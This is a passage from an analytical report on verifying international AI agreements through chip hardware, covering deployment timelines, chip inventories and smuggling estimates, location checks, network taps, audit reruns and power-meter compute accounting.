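| Scher and Thiergart | More secure AI chips | At least 2 years | Over 1 year | Over 3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Processor and enclosure beside the chip | 1–2 years | 1 year | 2–3 years |

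*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, from a forecasting blog, gives the longest estimate, 6 to 12 years from early 2026 for fully tamper-proof chips at all major data centers. It is based on a reading of CNAS in which tamper-proofing alone takes 4 to 8 years. CNAS's own summary includes tamper-proofing in the range of 18 months to 4 years, so the blog may have counted some of the deployment time twice. The blog's estimate for tamper-evident devices plus inspections is 3 to 8 years, close to the other estimates.

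The rough agreement between the estimates in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG reports, so their estimates are not fully independent. Nobody has yet taken a feature like this from specification to mass production for use between rival states, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists lead time among the questions that need research.

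Every estimate also starts when a skilled, well-funded team begins work, and for the most part that hasn't happened. The FlexHEG designers wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, to catch the data-center construction planned for 2025 to 2030. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in late 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype, but that none was active at the time of the blog's survey. It allows roughly another year for governments to draft a policy and chip companies to respond.

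Petrie and colleagues hope that commercial demand will lead companies to build some of the verification technology without a policy requiring it. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and Nvidia has already released confidential computing, which combines hardware-level encryption with attestation. A customized network card could later serve as the guarantee processor for a whole server. This hope seems reasonable for attestation, which customers already pay for, but it is weaker for enclosures that can withstand attack by a state. According to the blog, chipmakers would probably have invested more in such enclosures by now if buyers badly wanted them.

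### Nvidia's calendar

A feature that isn't ready in time for one chip has to wait for the next. Nvidia brings out a new data-center architecture every one to two years. It began shipping the current one, Rubin, in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Nvidia plans the next one, Feynman, for 2028.

The time needed to add a verification feature depends on which layer of the product it changes. Changing the die takes more than two years and changing the firmware takes one or two months, according to an informal estimate based on conversations with semiconductor companies. Changes to the circuit board fall in between. Adding a small controller might take a few months, while the time needed for a new memory layout depends on memory supply, which is very tight.

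Even a board-level controller could compute a short fingerprint of each set of model weights that the machine loads onto the chip. During training the weights keep changing, so the controller would keep producing new fingerprints, whereas a chip that only runs finished models would load the same few sets again and again. This test for training is imperfect, but it doesn't require any change to the die.

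Feynman is therefore the earliest Nvidia generation that could carry a new die-level feature, and by October 2026 even that was doubtful. A feature started that month would take more than two years, so it would be ready in late 2028 at the earliest. Unless Nvidia has already reserved a place for it, it would probably miss the first Feynman chips and have to wait for a later revision or the next architecture. Companies spread their tape-outs over years, so a late feature could still reach part of a generation. Board and firmware features could reach Feynman with time to spare, and firmware features could reach most Rubin chips.

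A project that started in October 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034 on Petrie and Aarne's range, and between spring 2032 and late 2034 on the CNAS range combined with Ansari's deployment figure. Ansari's pessimistic date for the end of today's concentration is 2032, which falls within the first range and right at the start of the second. His optimistic date, 2036, is later than both ranges. Judged by concentration alone, on-chip features would be ready in time for the optimistic date, but would be ready for the pessimistic one only if the work went quickly.

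### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

The second half of each estimate, the time for new chips to take over, is easier to check because it is mostly arithmetic. Let $K_0$ be the world's AI computing capacity on the day the first chips with the feature go on sale, and suppose that capacity grows by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ years the total is $K_0 g^t$. If every new chip carries the feature and nobody retires an old one, the capacity without it is still $K_0$. Its share of the total is

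$$\frac{K_0}{K_0 g^t} = g^{-t}.$$

| Growth per year | Without the feature after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

The top row uses Epoch AI's estimate that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The middle row is probably a better guide to the next few years. Computing power sold per quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's production forecasts for Nvidia imply a similar rate for the world's stock, roughly 2.4-fold a year through 2028, if Nvidia continues to account for about 65% of new capacity. The bottom row assumes slower growth, which Petrie and Aarne warn may come after 2030, when AI would start to use a significant fraction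 of the world's electricity. At 1.5-fold growth, it would take almost nine years to bring the unmodified share down to 3%, instead of three years at 3.3-fold growth.

The formula also helps reconcile the published deployment times. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, 30% of it lacks the feature after one year, between 4% and 1% after the 2.7 to 3.9 years in Petrie and Aarne, and less than 1% after four years. Scher and Thiergart's "over a year" and the four years that Ansari cites can both be right, because they refer to different degrees of coverage.

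It is optimistic to assume that every chip designer would adopt the feature from the first day. New generations do take over sales quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* shows that Blackwell largely displaced the H100 and H200 within about a year, and that one Blackwell model, the B300, came to provide most of the computing power Nvidia sold. But if only Nvidia adopted the feature, about a third of new capacity would lack it, and the unmodified share could never fall much below that however long inspectors waited. If everyone except Huawei adopted it, the minimum would be around 3% at the sales shares of late 2025.

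### The cost of a year's delay

If chipmakers introduce the feature $s$ years later, the stock of unmodified chips on the day of introduction is $K_0 g^s$ instead of $K_0$. At 3.3-fold annual growth, missing one Nvidia architecture, a delay of perhaps two years, multiplies that stock by about 11. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 3.3-fold growth, it would have 66 million after one more year and about 218 million after two. At 2.5-fold growth, the figures would be 50 million and 125 million.

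Until chips with built-in verification go on sale, fast growth in computing capacity rapidly adds to the number of chips without it. After that, growth makes the older chips a small minority within a few years. Their smaller share doesn't reduce the absolute amount of unmonitored compute, on which Barnett's argument rests. Suppose the feature arrives at the end of 2028 and capacity grows 2.5-fold a year throughout. By the end of 2031, only 6% of the world's capacity would lack the feature, but that 6% would be about 310 million H100-equivalents, more than 15 times everything installed at the end of 2025.

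These calculations leave out retirements, which would lower both the share and the amount. Data-center owners replace chips that cost more in electricity and floor space than they earn, and old chips also fail. Petrie and Aarne go further and treat old chips as displaced once they are no longer competitive for frontier development. That is reasonable if only frontier development is dangerous. But a state that wants to train a forbidden system in secret cares less about efficiency and could use chips that no cloud company would keep. Retired chips may also be sold rather than destroyed, which would pass unmodified hardware to buyers whom inspectors may not know about.

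## Counting the AI chips that already exist

An agreement also needs a baseline inventory of the chips already sold, because tracking new production doesn't cover them. Without one, inspectors could check only the sites that each side chose to declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced this problem in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recount in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the agency's early reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

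Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors reliably track all new chips, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. But a chip they miss in that search may stay outside the agreement for the rest of its working life.

### From sales records to a reconciled total

The count would probably begin with the producers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia or a server maker, but others buy through a few large distributors and then a scattered network of small resellers, so the record of the first sale often doesn't show who has the chip now.

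Serial numbers help connect the records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a unique ID for every state-of-the-art chip and a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare such a registry with fab output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. A printed serial number is easy to forge, but many recent chips, when switched on, can confirm their identity with the secret key they use for remote attestation.

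Owners would then declare what they have, and inspectors would visit to look for a random sample of the declared chips. The sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction $f$ of the chips on a list is missing and inspectors check $n$ of them at random, the probability of finding at least one missing chip is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, however long the list is. But a sample drawn from an owner's declaration cannot include chips the owner left out, so inspectors should draw at least part of the sample from the producers' records and ask where those chips are.

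They must also check that the equipment they see is real. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the men fooled inspectors with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing that the equipment works and recalling chips at random. An owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a recalled chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which leaves little time to fetch it from another country. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, so this need not disrupt them much. The proposal is meant for US export controls, though, and rival states would need a jointly run office to receive the chips.

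The last step is to reconcile the totals. Let $P$ be all the chips ever produced, $D$ those that inspectors have confirmed at declared sites, $T$ those in transit or unsold, and $X$ those confirmed destroyed. The gap is

$$G = P - D - T - X.$$

Because $G$ is a small difference between large numbers, a modest error in any of them can be larger than $G$ itself. Serial numbers reduce this problem because inspectors can match individual chips and learn which ones are missing. But $P$ still has to be right, and a government that wanted to hide chips could start by falsifying the reported output of its own fabs.

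### What open sources can trace

Nobody has made an official count of existing AI chips, but outsiders can trace many of them to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's ownership data cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The data list 15.7 million of these under named companies, 1.12 million under China, and 3.36 million under other or unknown owners.

These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since they match the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's data and China's share of it, just over 5%. This matters to an inspector with a list of serial numbers, because a million H100-equivalents could be about 430,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips or more than three million of Nvidia's older A100s.

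The figures also need updating. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a bookkeeping error inflated the "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents until mid-April 2026. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, their 3.36 million should be closer to 2.4 million. Either way, the most detailed public count contained an error about as large as the gap it was meant to measure. Two weeks after the correction, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the data, and its central estimate would bring the Chinese-owned total to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. All of these figures are for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so they would cover less than half of what exists by the end of that year.

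Even a chip with a known owner can be hard to find. Epoch AI's ownership data attribute 78% of the total to named companies, but its separate survey of data centers has located facilities holding only 15%. That survey looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers could do much better. Customs records give a rougher picture. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

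An owner's records can look complete even when its chips are not where they should be. For example, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, although nobody has proved this. Ordinary delays can also cause gaps. Epoch AI counts most chips when the designer delivers them, often to a server assembler, and they can take months to reach a working data center. In late 2025, the five largest designers shipped chips with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s each month, so a one-month delay would make that much compute hard to locate.

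A chip's user may not be its owner, since companies such as OpenAI rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI can only give a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind's use at the end of 2025, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its own researchers and its cloud customers. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China that includes Western cloud services, well above the 1.8 million or so that Chinese companies seem to own. An inventory can establish a chip's owner and location, but finding out who used it, and for what, takes billing records or monitoring of the chip itself.

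### Checking location by signal delay

Inspectors can help establish a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message.

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. It can't prepare the answer in advance, because it doesn't know the number until it arrives.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip and notes the total time $t$.
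4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

Suppose a company says its chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 600 kilometers of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A long delay proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the connection may be slow.

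Checking chips' locations is cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that it would take 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 to $12.5 million a year. The firmware might add less than $1 million. Researchers have tried a basic version of the check on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. A pending US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips.

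A determined state could defeat this location check by extracting a chip's secret key, which would let a computer near the landmark server answer for a chip that is somewhere else. It could also take over a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fiber-optic lines could shorten the delay and make a chip seem closer than it is. This should work only against a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, because no line can carry a signal faster than light.

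For an inventory, missing responses to delay checks are a bigger problem than faked ones. A chip can't respond if it is in a crate or warehouse, or if its owner has switched it off, disconnected it or declined the firmware update. Inspectors can't tell from a missing response whether the chip is broken, stored or smuggled, so the registry needs a rule that triggers a visit or a return request when a chip hasn't responded for too long. Chips that aren't in the registry are never sent a message, so the first inventory has to be made another way before delay checks can keep it up to date.

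### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the gap. The main published estimates cover chips taken into China in violation of US export controls. CNAS (2025) published the first, covering only 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended it through 2025, and Epoch AI then built its own model.

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
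|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | About 103,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI reached its figure of 660,000 by averaging two models. The first, based on exports, adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that known cases are about a quarter of the total, which gives 530,000. The second, based on sellers in China, multiplies their likely number in 2024, 38 to 150, by the chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. After an addition for buyers who arrange their own imports, this gives 700,000.

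The similar results offer limited reassurance because the estimates are not fully independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS. The assumption that a quarter of smuggling gets noticed is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about 90% of the alleged diversions, so the total would change a lot if either allegation proved false.

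Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' customs figures seldom match exactly, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by careless record-keeping. The gap supports the view that smuggling is widespread, although it covers only one route and doesn't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 1.6 million smuggled chips.

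Smugglers hide these chips mainly from the US government. Selling them inside China is legal, so if China joined an agreement, its authorities could probably find many of them by asking the sellers and promising not to punish the owners. The United States would then have to decide whether to trust China's count.

### A constant percentage of a growing stock

Suppose that nobody could account for 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is one million, about the number Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, though this is their judgment rather than a measurement. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and record-keeping stays the same, so that 5% of new chips are also unaccounted for, the number of unaccounted-for chips will also grow 2.5-fold a year.

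The registry also loses track of chips it has recorded when their owners sell them without reporting the sale, go bankrupt or keep poor records. The last column below assumes that this happens each year to 2% of the chips on record at the start of the year. The 2% is only for illustration.

| End of year | World stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | Gap at a constant 5% (millions) | Gap with 2% of records lost each year (millions) |
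|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 125 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 2028 | 313 | 15.6 | 19.3 |

Most of the growth in the gap comes from new chips that nobody recorded properly, so registering every chip when it is first sold would limit the gap more than tracking down old ones.

Old chips also leave service, but this does little to shrink the gap while the stock is growing so fast. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, only about 2.6% of it is more than four years old, so even if every chip stopped working after four years, the gap would shrink by less than 3%. At 1.5-fold growth, it would shrink by about 20%. Real chips last longer than four years. In a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. These were fairly new chips, and older ones probably fail more often, but governments can't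 count on hardware failure to clear the legacy stock. Retirement can also create new gaps, since an owner may report a chip as scrapped and then sell it.

### Gathering the chips into monitored facilities

Scher and colleagues would move scattered chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Large data centers could stay where they are and be monitored there. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

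Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in these clusters, then update it every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and get it approved. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a country couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped.

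The limit of 16 comes from how long a forbidden training run would take. The treaty bans training with more than $10^{24}$ operations. At half of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need two years to do that many, and 100 would need 117 days. A cluster of 10,000 could do it in a little over a day, which is why the plan starts with the biggest sites:

| Deadline | Clusters to be registered (H100-equivalents) |
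|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

This schedule contradicts the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days for all clusters of more than 16 chips. The two-year schedule seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also acknowledge that a staged approach gives a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

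The early deadlines start on Day 1, so governments can meet them only by preparing before the treaty takes effect. By then, they should already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and have sites ready for the chips that have to move. The plan works better against careless or secretive owners than against a state that sabotages its own count. Against such a state, Scher and colleagues rely on spot checks of sales records, whistleblowers, foreign intelligence and surprise inspections.

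### Whether it is already too late

Some of this evidence suggests that it is already too late for an inventory that has to find every chip. Millions of chips were in use before anyone proposed a registry, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system for tracking them. Even the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly three times the size of the largest training cluster Barnett considers.

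An inventory can leave some chips unfound, however, as long as nobody could gather enough of them in secret to break the rules. How many that takes depends on the compute threshold, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set very different ones. On the same assumptions about chip speed, these are the clusters that could reach each threshold in 117 days:

- $10^{24}$ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues, takes 100 H100-equivalents.
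- $10^{25}$, the limit in Al Ramiah and colleagues, takes 1,000.
- $10^{27}$, the limit in two other proposals from 2025, takes 100,000.

If a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, a violator would need 100,000 of them to break the highest limit but only 100 to break the lowest. The missing chips are probably spread among many owners, from universities to small cloud companies, and few of those could assemble 100,000, though a state might. A good inventory could therefore still leave a secret run very hard at the highest limit, but the smuggling figures show that it could not rule one out for China without Chinese cooperation. At the lowest limit, no realistic inventory would be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues accept this and combine the chip count with a ban on research that would make small clusters more dangerous.

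Delay makes the count harder at any threshold, but some preparation is cheap and needs no treaty. Chipmakers could keep permanent records of the serial number and first buyer of every chip they sell, and governments could require resellers to report each transfer. A registry built in 2030 could use those records, but inspectors would have to search for any chip resold without one.

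## Adding verification to chips already installed

Hundreds of millions of H100-equivalents may enter service without built-in verification features. If inspectors can monitor chips from outside, these chips are a problem mainly where inspectors can't find them or can't get access to them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest survey of the options. This RAND working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One layer uses features on the chip itself. Two use devices outside the chip: network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance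 by itself once fully built, but they expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Software readings and timed tests

The quickest retrofit would be a software update. GPUs already have counters that track how busy they are and how much memory they use, and a data center could send these readings to inspectors almost immediately. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Even the H100 has no tamper-proof log. Nvidia's confidential computing doesn't close this gap, because Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats it covers. Software readings are therefore useful when an operator wants to be transparent, but otherwise they are weak evidence.

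Monfared and colleagues tested a different approach, which trusts neither the GPU nor the computer it is plugged into. An inspector's server sends the GPU a problem, then checks both the answer and how long it took. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer tends to arrive late. They tried four kinds of problem:

- a trial-and-error search, which occupies many of the GPU's cores at once
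- a long chain of calculations that each need the previous result, so extra cores can't shorten it
- a large matrix multiplication, which occupies the circuits that do most of the work in AI models
- a memory test, in which the server fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for an answer that depends on it

Running a language model alongside the search slowed the answers on Nvidia's small T4 chip, and a model with seven billion parameters slowed them more than one with about a billion. The clearest result came from the memory test on an H100, which used 60 gigabytes of random data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was outside the GPU's memory, so inspectors could easily tell whether the owner had moved it out to make room for something else.

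The first three tests ran continuously, which raised power use and noticeably slowed the chip's real work. The memory test ran only occasionally and had almost no effect on speed or power use, but it occupies memory that a large model would need. It therefore seems best suited to chips that an owner has declared idle, for example during an agreed pause. On a chip in use, a late answer shows only that something else was running. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss a violation, and they don't claim to prove which computation a chip carried out.

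### Network taps

Chips in a cluster exchange data constantly, and a data center that serves a finished model takes in prompts and sends out answers. A tap can copy this traffic by splitting the light in an optical fiber. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every connection between a data center and the outside world. Their system would work as follows:

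1. A device on the connection computes a hash of each block of traffic. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one character of the data changes, and nobody can work backward from it to the original.
2. The device sends the hashes to the inspectors. The operator stores the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the operator has to put the matching data into a secure facility for checking. If the data doesn't produce the same hash, the operator has failed the check.

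The device also standardizes the timing and labels of the messages, which could otherwise carry hidden information. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. As a result, neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

The hashes prevent the operator from changing its account afterwards. They don't show that the work was permitted, or stop a hidden computation inside the data center. The aim is to make it very hard to get the results of such a computation out unnoticed, which works only if the tapped connections are the only way out. Guards and other sensors have to ensure this, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

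Cankaya and colleagues estimate the cost of storage for a data center with 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation. If each GPU produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and each token goes out in a 200-byte message, the operator has to store 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives would cost around €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the price of 100,000 H100s, which was roughly $3 billion in 2025. The estimate leaves out servers, electricity and staff, but it is also based on very wasteful storage, and they think the operator could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

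Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a prototype in a few months, but nobody has built one yet. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times less than the data center in their example would send. Other researchers have built devices with some of the same functions that run at 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Inspectors can't always reproduce a model's answers exactly, which is a harder problem because the small discrepancies they would have to tolerate could hide information. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, about 40 megabits a second could escape this way from a data center with 200,000 GPUs, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

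Taps at the boundary also work better for finished models than for training. A model in use sends out a steady stream of answers, while a training run can go on for months inside the building and produce only a set of weights at the end. The network tap layer in Baker and colleagues therefore intercepts traffic between the chips themselves. This would show training directly, but the volume of data is far larger. Researchers still need a method for confirming from this traffic that the cluster ran only the declared work. The strongest versions would also need new hardware next to the chips, so they would not be simple retrofits.

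### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors with a reliable record still need to check that the declared work happened. Repeating all of it would take a second data center, but they can repeat a random sample on a small cluster. The sample can be small, as it can when sampling chips for an inventory. If 3,000 random checks all succeed, inspectors can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false.

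*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya published by MIRI, describes a system for rival states based on this idea. Taps record the traffic of each group of perhaps a few hundred chips. When inspectors challenge a hash, the operator sends the matching data to an audit room inside its own facility, so no customer data or model weights leave the building. The room contains at least three groups of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. Each group re-runs the work, and no verdict leaves the room unless their results agree.

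Re-running an AI model in reasonable time requires an AI chip, and AI chips are too complex for anyone to rule out tampering. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He proposes giving the AI chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed result. A small, simple processor holds the claimed result and compares it with the chip's output. The AI chip can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed result.

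This works best if a rerun gives exactly the same result as the original. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that reruns can be exact if the operator records a few details, including the software version, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests each chip processed at once. He has demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier system.

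Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit room. They let an operator prove that it did a computation correctly without showing anyone the data, but they are still slow. One system needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

Cankaya's design targets are for the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. He doesn't yet have a cost estimate to show that he can meet them. The deployment target is more believable for the taps than for the rest of the retrofit, because Deutsche Börse already uses 60 taps to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange, whereas the audit room exists only as a design.

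He also assumes that a state breaking the agreement wants to keep the violation secret. Such a state has to escape detection every time, so inspectors don't need to catch every attempt. But they do need to distinguish cheating from ordinary faults, because the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every faulty chip as a violation, and a cheater would have little to fear if they excused every failed check. Cankaya leaves it to the parties to agree on a procedure for making this distinction.

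Even a sampling system that works perfectly may be too coarse for a strict agreement. If the false records account for 0.1% of the computing in a data center with 100,000 H100s, they equal the work of 100 chips. Those chips could reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about four months. Under a limit of $10^{27}$ operations, the same error would hardly matter.

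### What a power meter can rule out

Sampling checks the work an operator declares. To look for undeclared work in the same building, inspectors can estimate how much computation the chips did in total and subtract the declared part, a method called compute accounting. The estimate has to be based on something the operator can't falsify, such as a power meter on the electricity supply.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how precise such an estimate can be. They measured the energy used per operation on an Nvidia A100. It varied about 25-fold depending on the type of calculation and the data, and twofold within the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The same energy use can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

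Undeclared work can go unnoticed only if its energy use falls within the uncertainty of the estimate and it fits into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues combined these two limits into one number, $\beta$, which is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the meter readings can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period.

| What inspectors have | $\beta$ for any undeclared work | $\beta$ for 16-bit work only |
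|---|---|---|
| Power meter, with the declared type of arithmetic confirmed | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| Plus reruns of the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Plus an assumption that undeclared work resembles a tested AI workload | 0.071 | – |
| Plus a narrower range for idle power | 0.059 | – |

The share can exceed 1 because a chip performs some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. The 16-bit column is probably more relevant to a secret attempt to train a frontier model. These numbers are all upper bounds that assume everything favors the operator at once, which may be physically impossible. In an actual test with only the meter and the type of arithmetic known, Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work worth at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

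The improvement from reruns depends on inspectors knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet measure reliably. Without that knowledge, $\beta$ stays around 1. Antennas beside the rack might help in future. The bottom two rows also rely on assumptions about what the undeclared work would be, and inspectors may not be able to justify those assumptions.

The experiment's results are probably too optimistic for a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues took most of their measurements on one GPU. They read the energy from the chip's own counter, whereas inspectors would use an external meter that also picks up cooling and other equipment. They could not vary the clock speed, and they have no method for combining the bounds of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues say research is still needed on a closely related problem, predicting how much power a given workload should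 use on a given cluster.

### An example of compute accounting

Suppose a declared cluster has 10,000 H100s, each able to perform about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and inspectors check a period of 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds. Its capacity is

$$C = 10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

The operator declares work worth 40% of this, or $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and inspectors confirm it by re-running samples. The remaining 60%, $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, is unused according to the operator. If $h$ is the declared share of capacity, the most undeclared 16-bit work that could have taken place is

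$$U_{\max} = \min(\beta C,\ (1-h)C).$$

With only a power meter, $\beta$ is 0.66. This is more than the unused 60%, so the meter adds nothing to what inspectors already know from the cluster's size. With reruns at a known clock speed, $\beta$ falls to 0.23, which leaves room for $2.0 \times 10^{25}$ undeclared operations. With every assumption in the table, $\beta$ falls to 0.059, which leaves room for $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

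In the best case, inspectors could rule out a secret run of $10^{25}$ operations, the limit in Al Ramiah and colleagues, but not one of $10^{24}$. Because the error is a percentage, the number of operations it could hide grows with the size of the cluster and the length of the period. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the best case would leave room for about $5 \times 10^{25}$ secret operations in 100 days, five times the limit.

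These margins would be much more tolerable at a limit of $10^{27}$ operations. Staying within the measurement error, an operator using 23% of the larger cluster would need more than 16 months to reach the limit, and one using 5.9% would need over five years. These estimates apply results from one A100 to a large cluster of newer chips, so they show only roughly how much precision each limit would require.

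### Enclosures and guards

Taps and meters are little use if the operator can disconnect or bypass them. Tamper-evident enclosures could protect servers, cables and sensors, and inspectors would check a random sample of the seals when they visit. An intact seal is evidence that the equipment inside is still as the inspectors left it, but it doesn't show what the chips computed.

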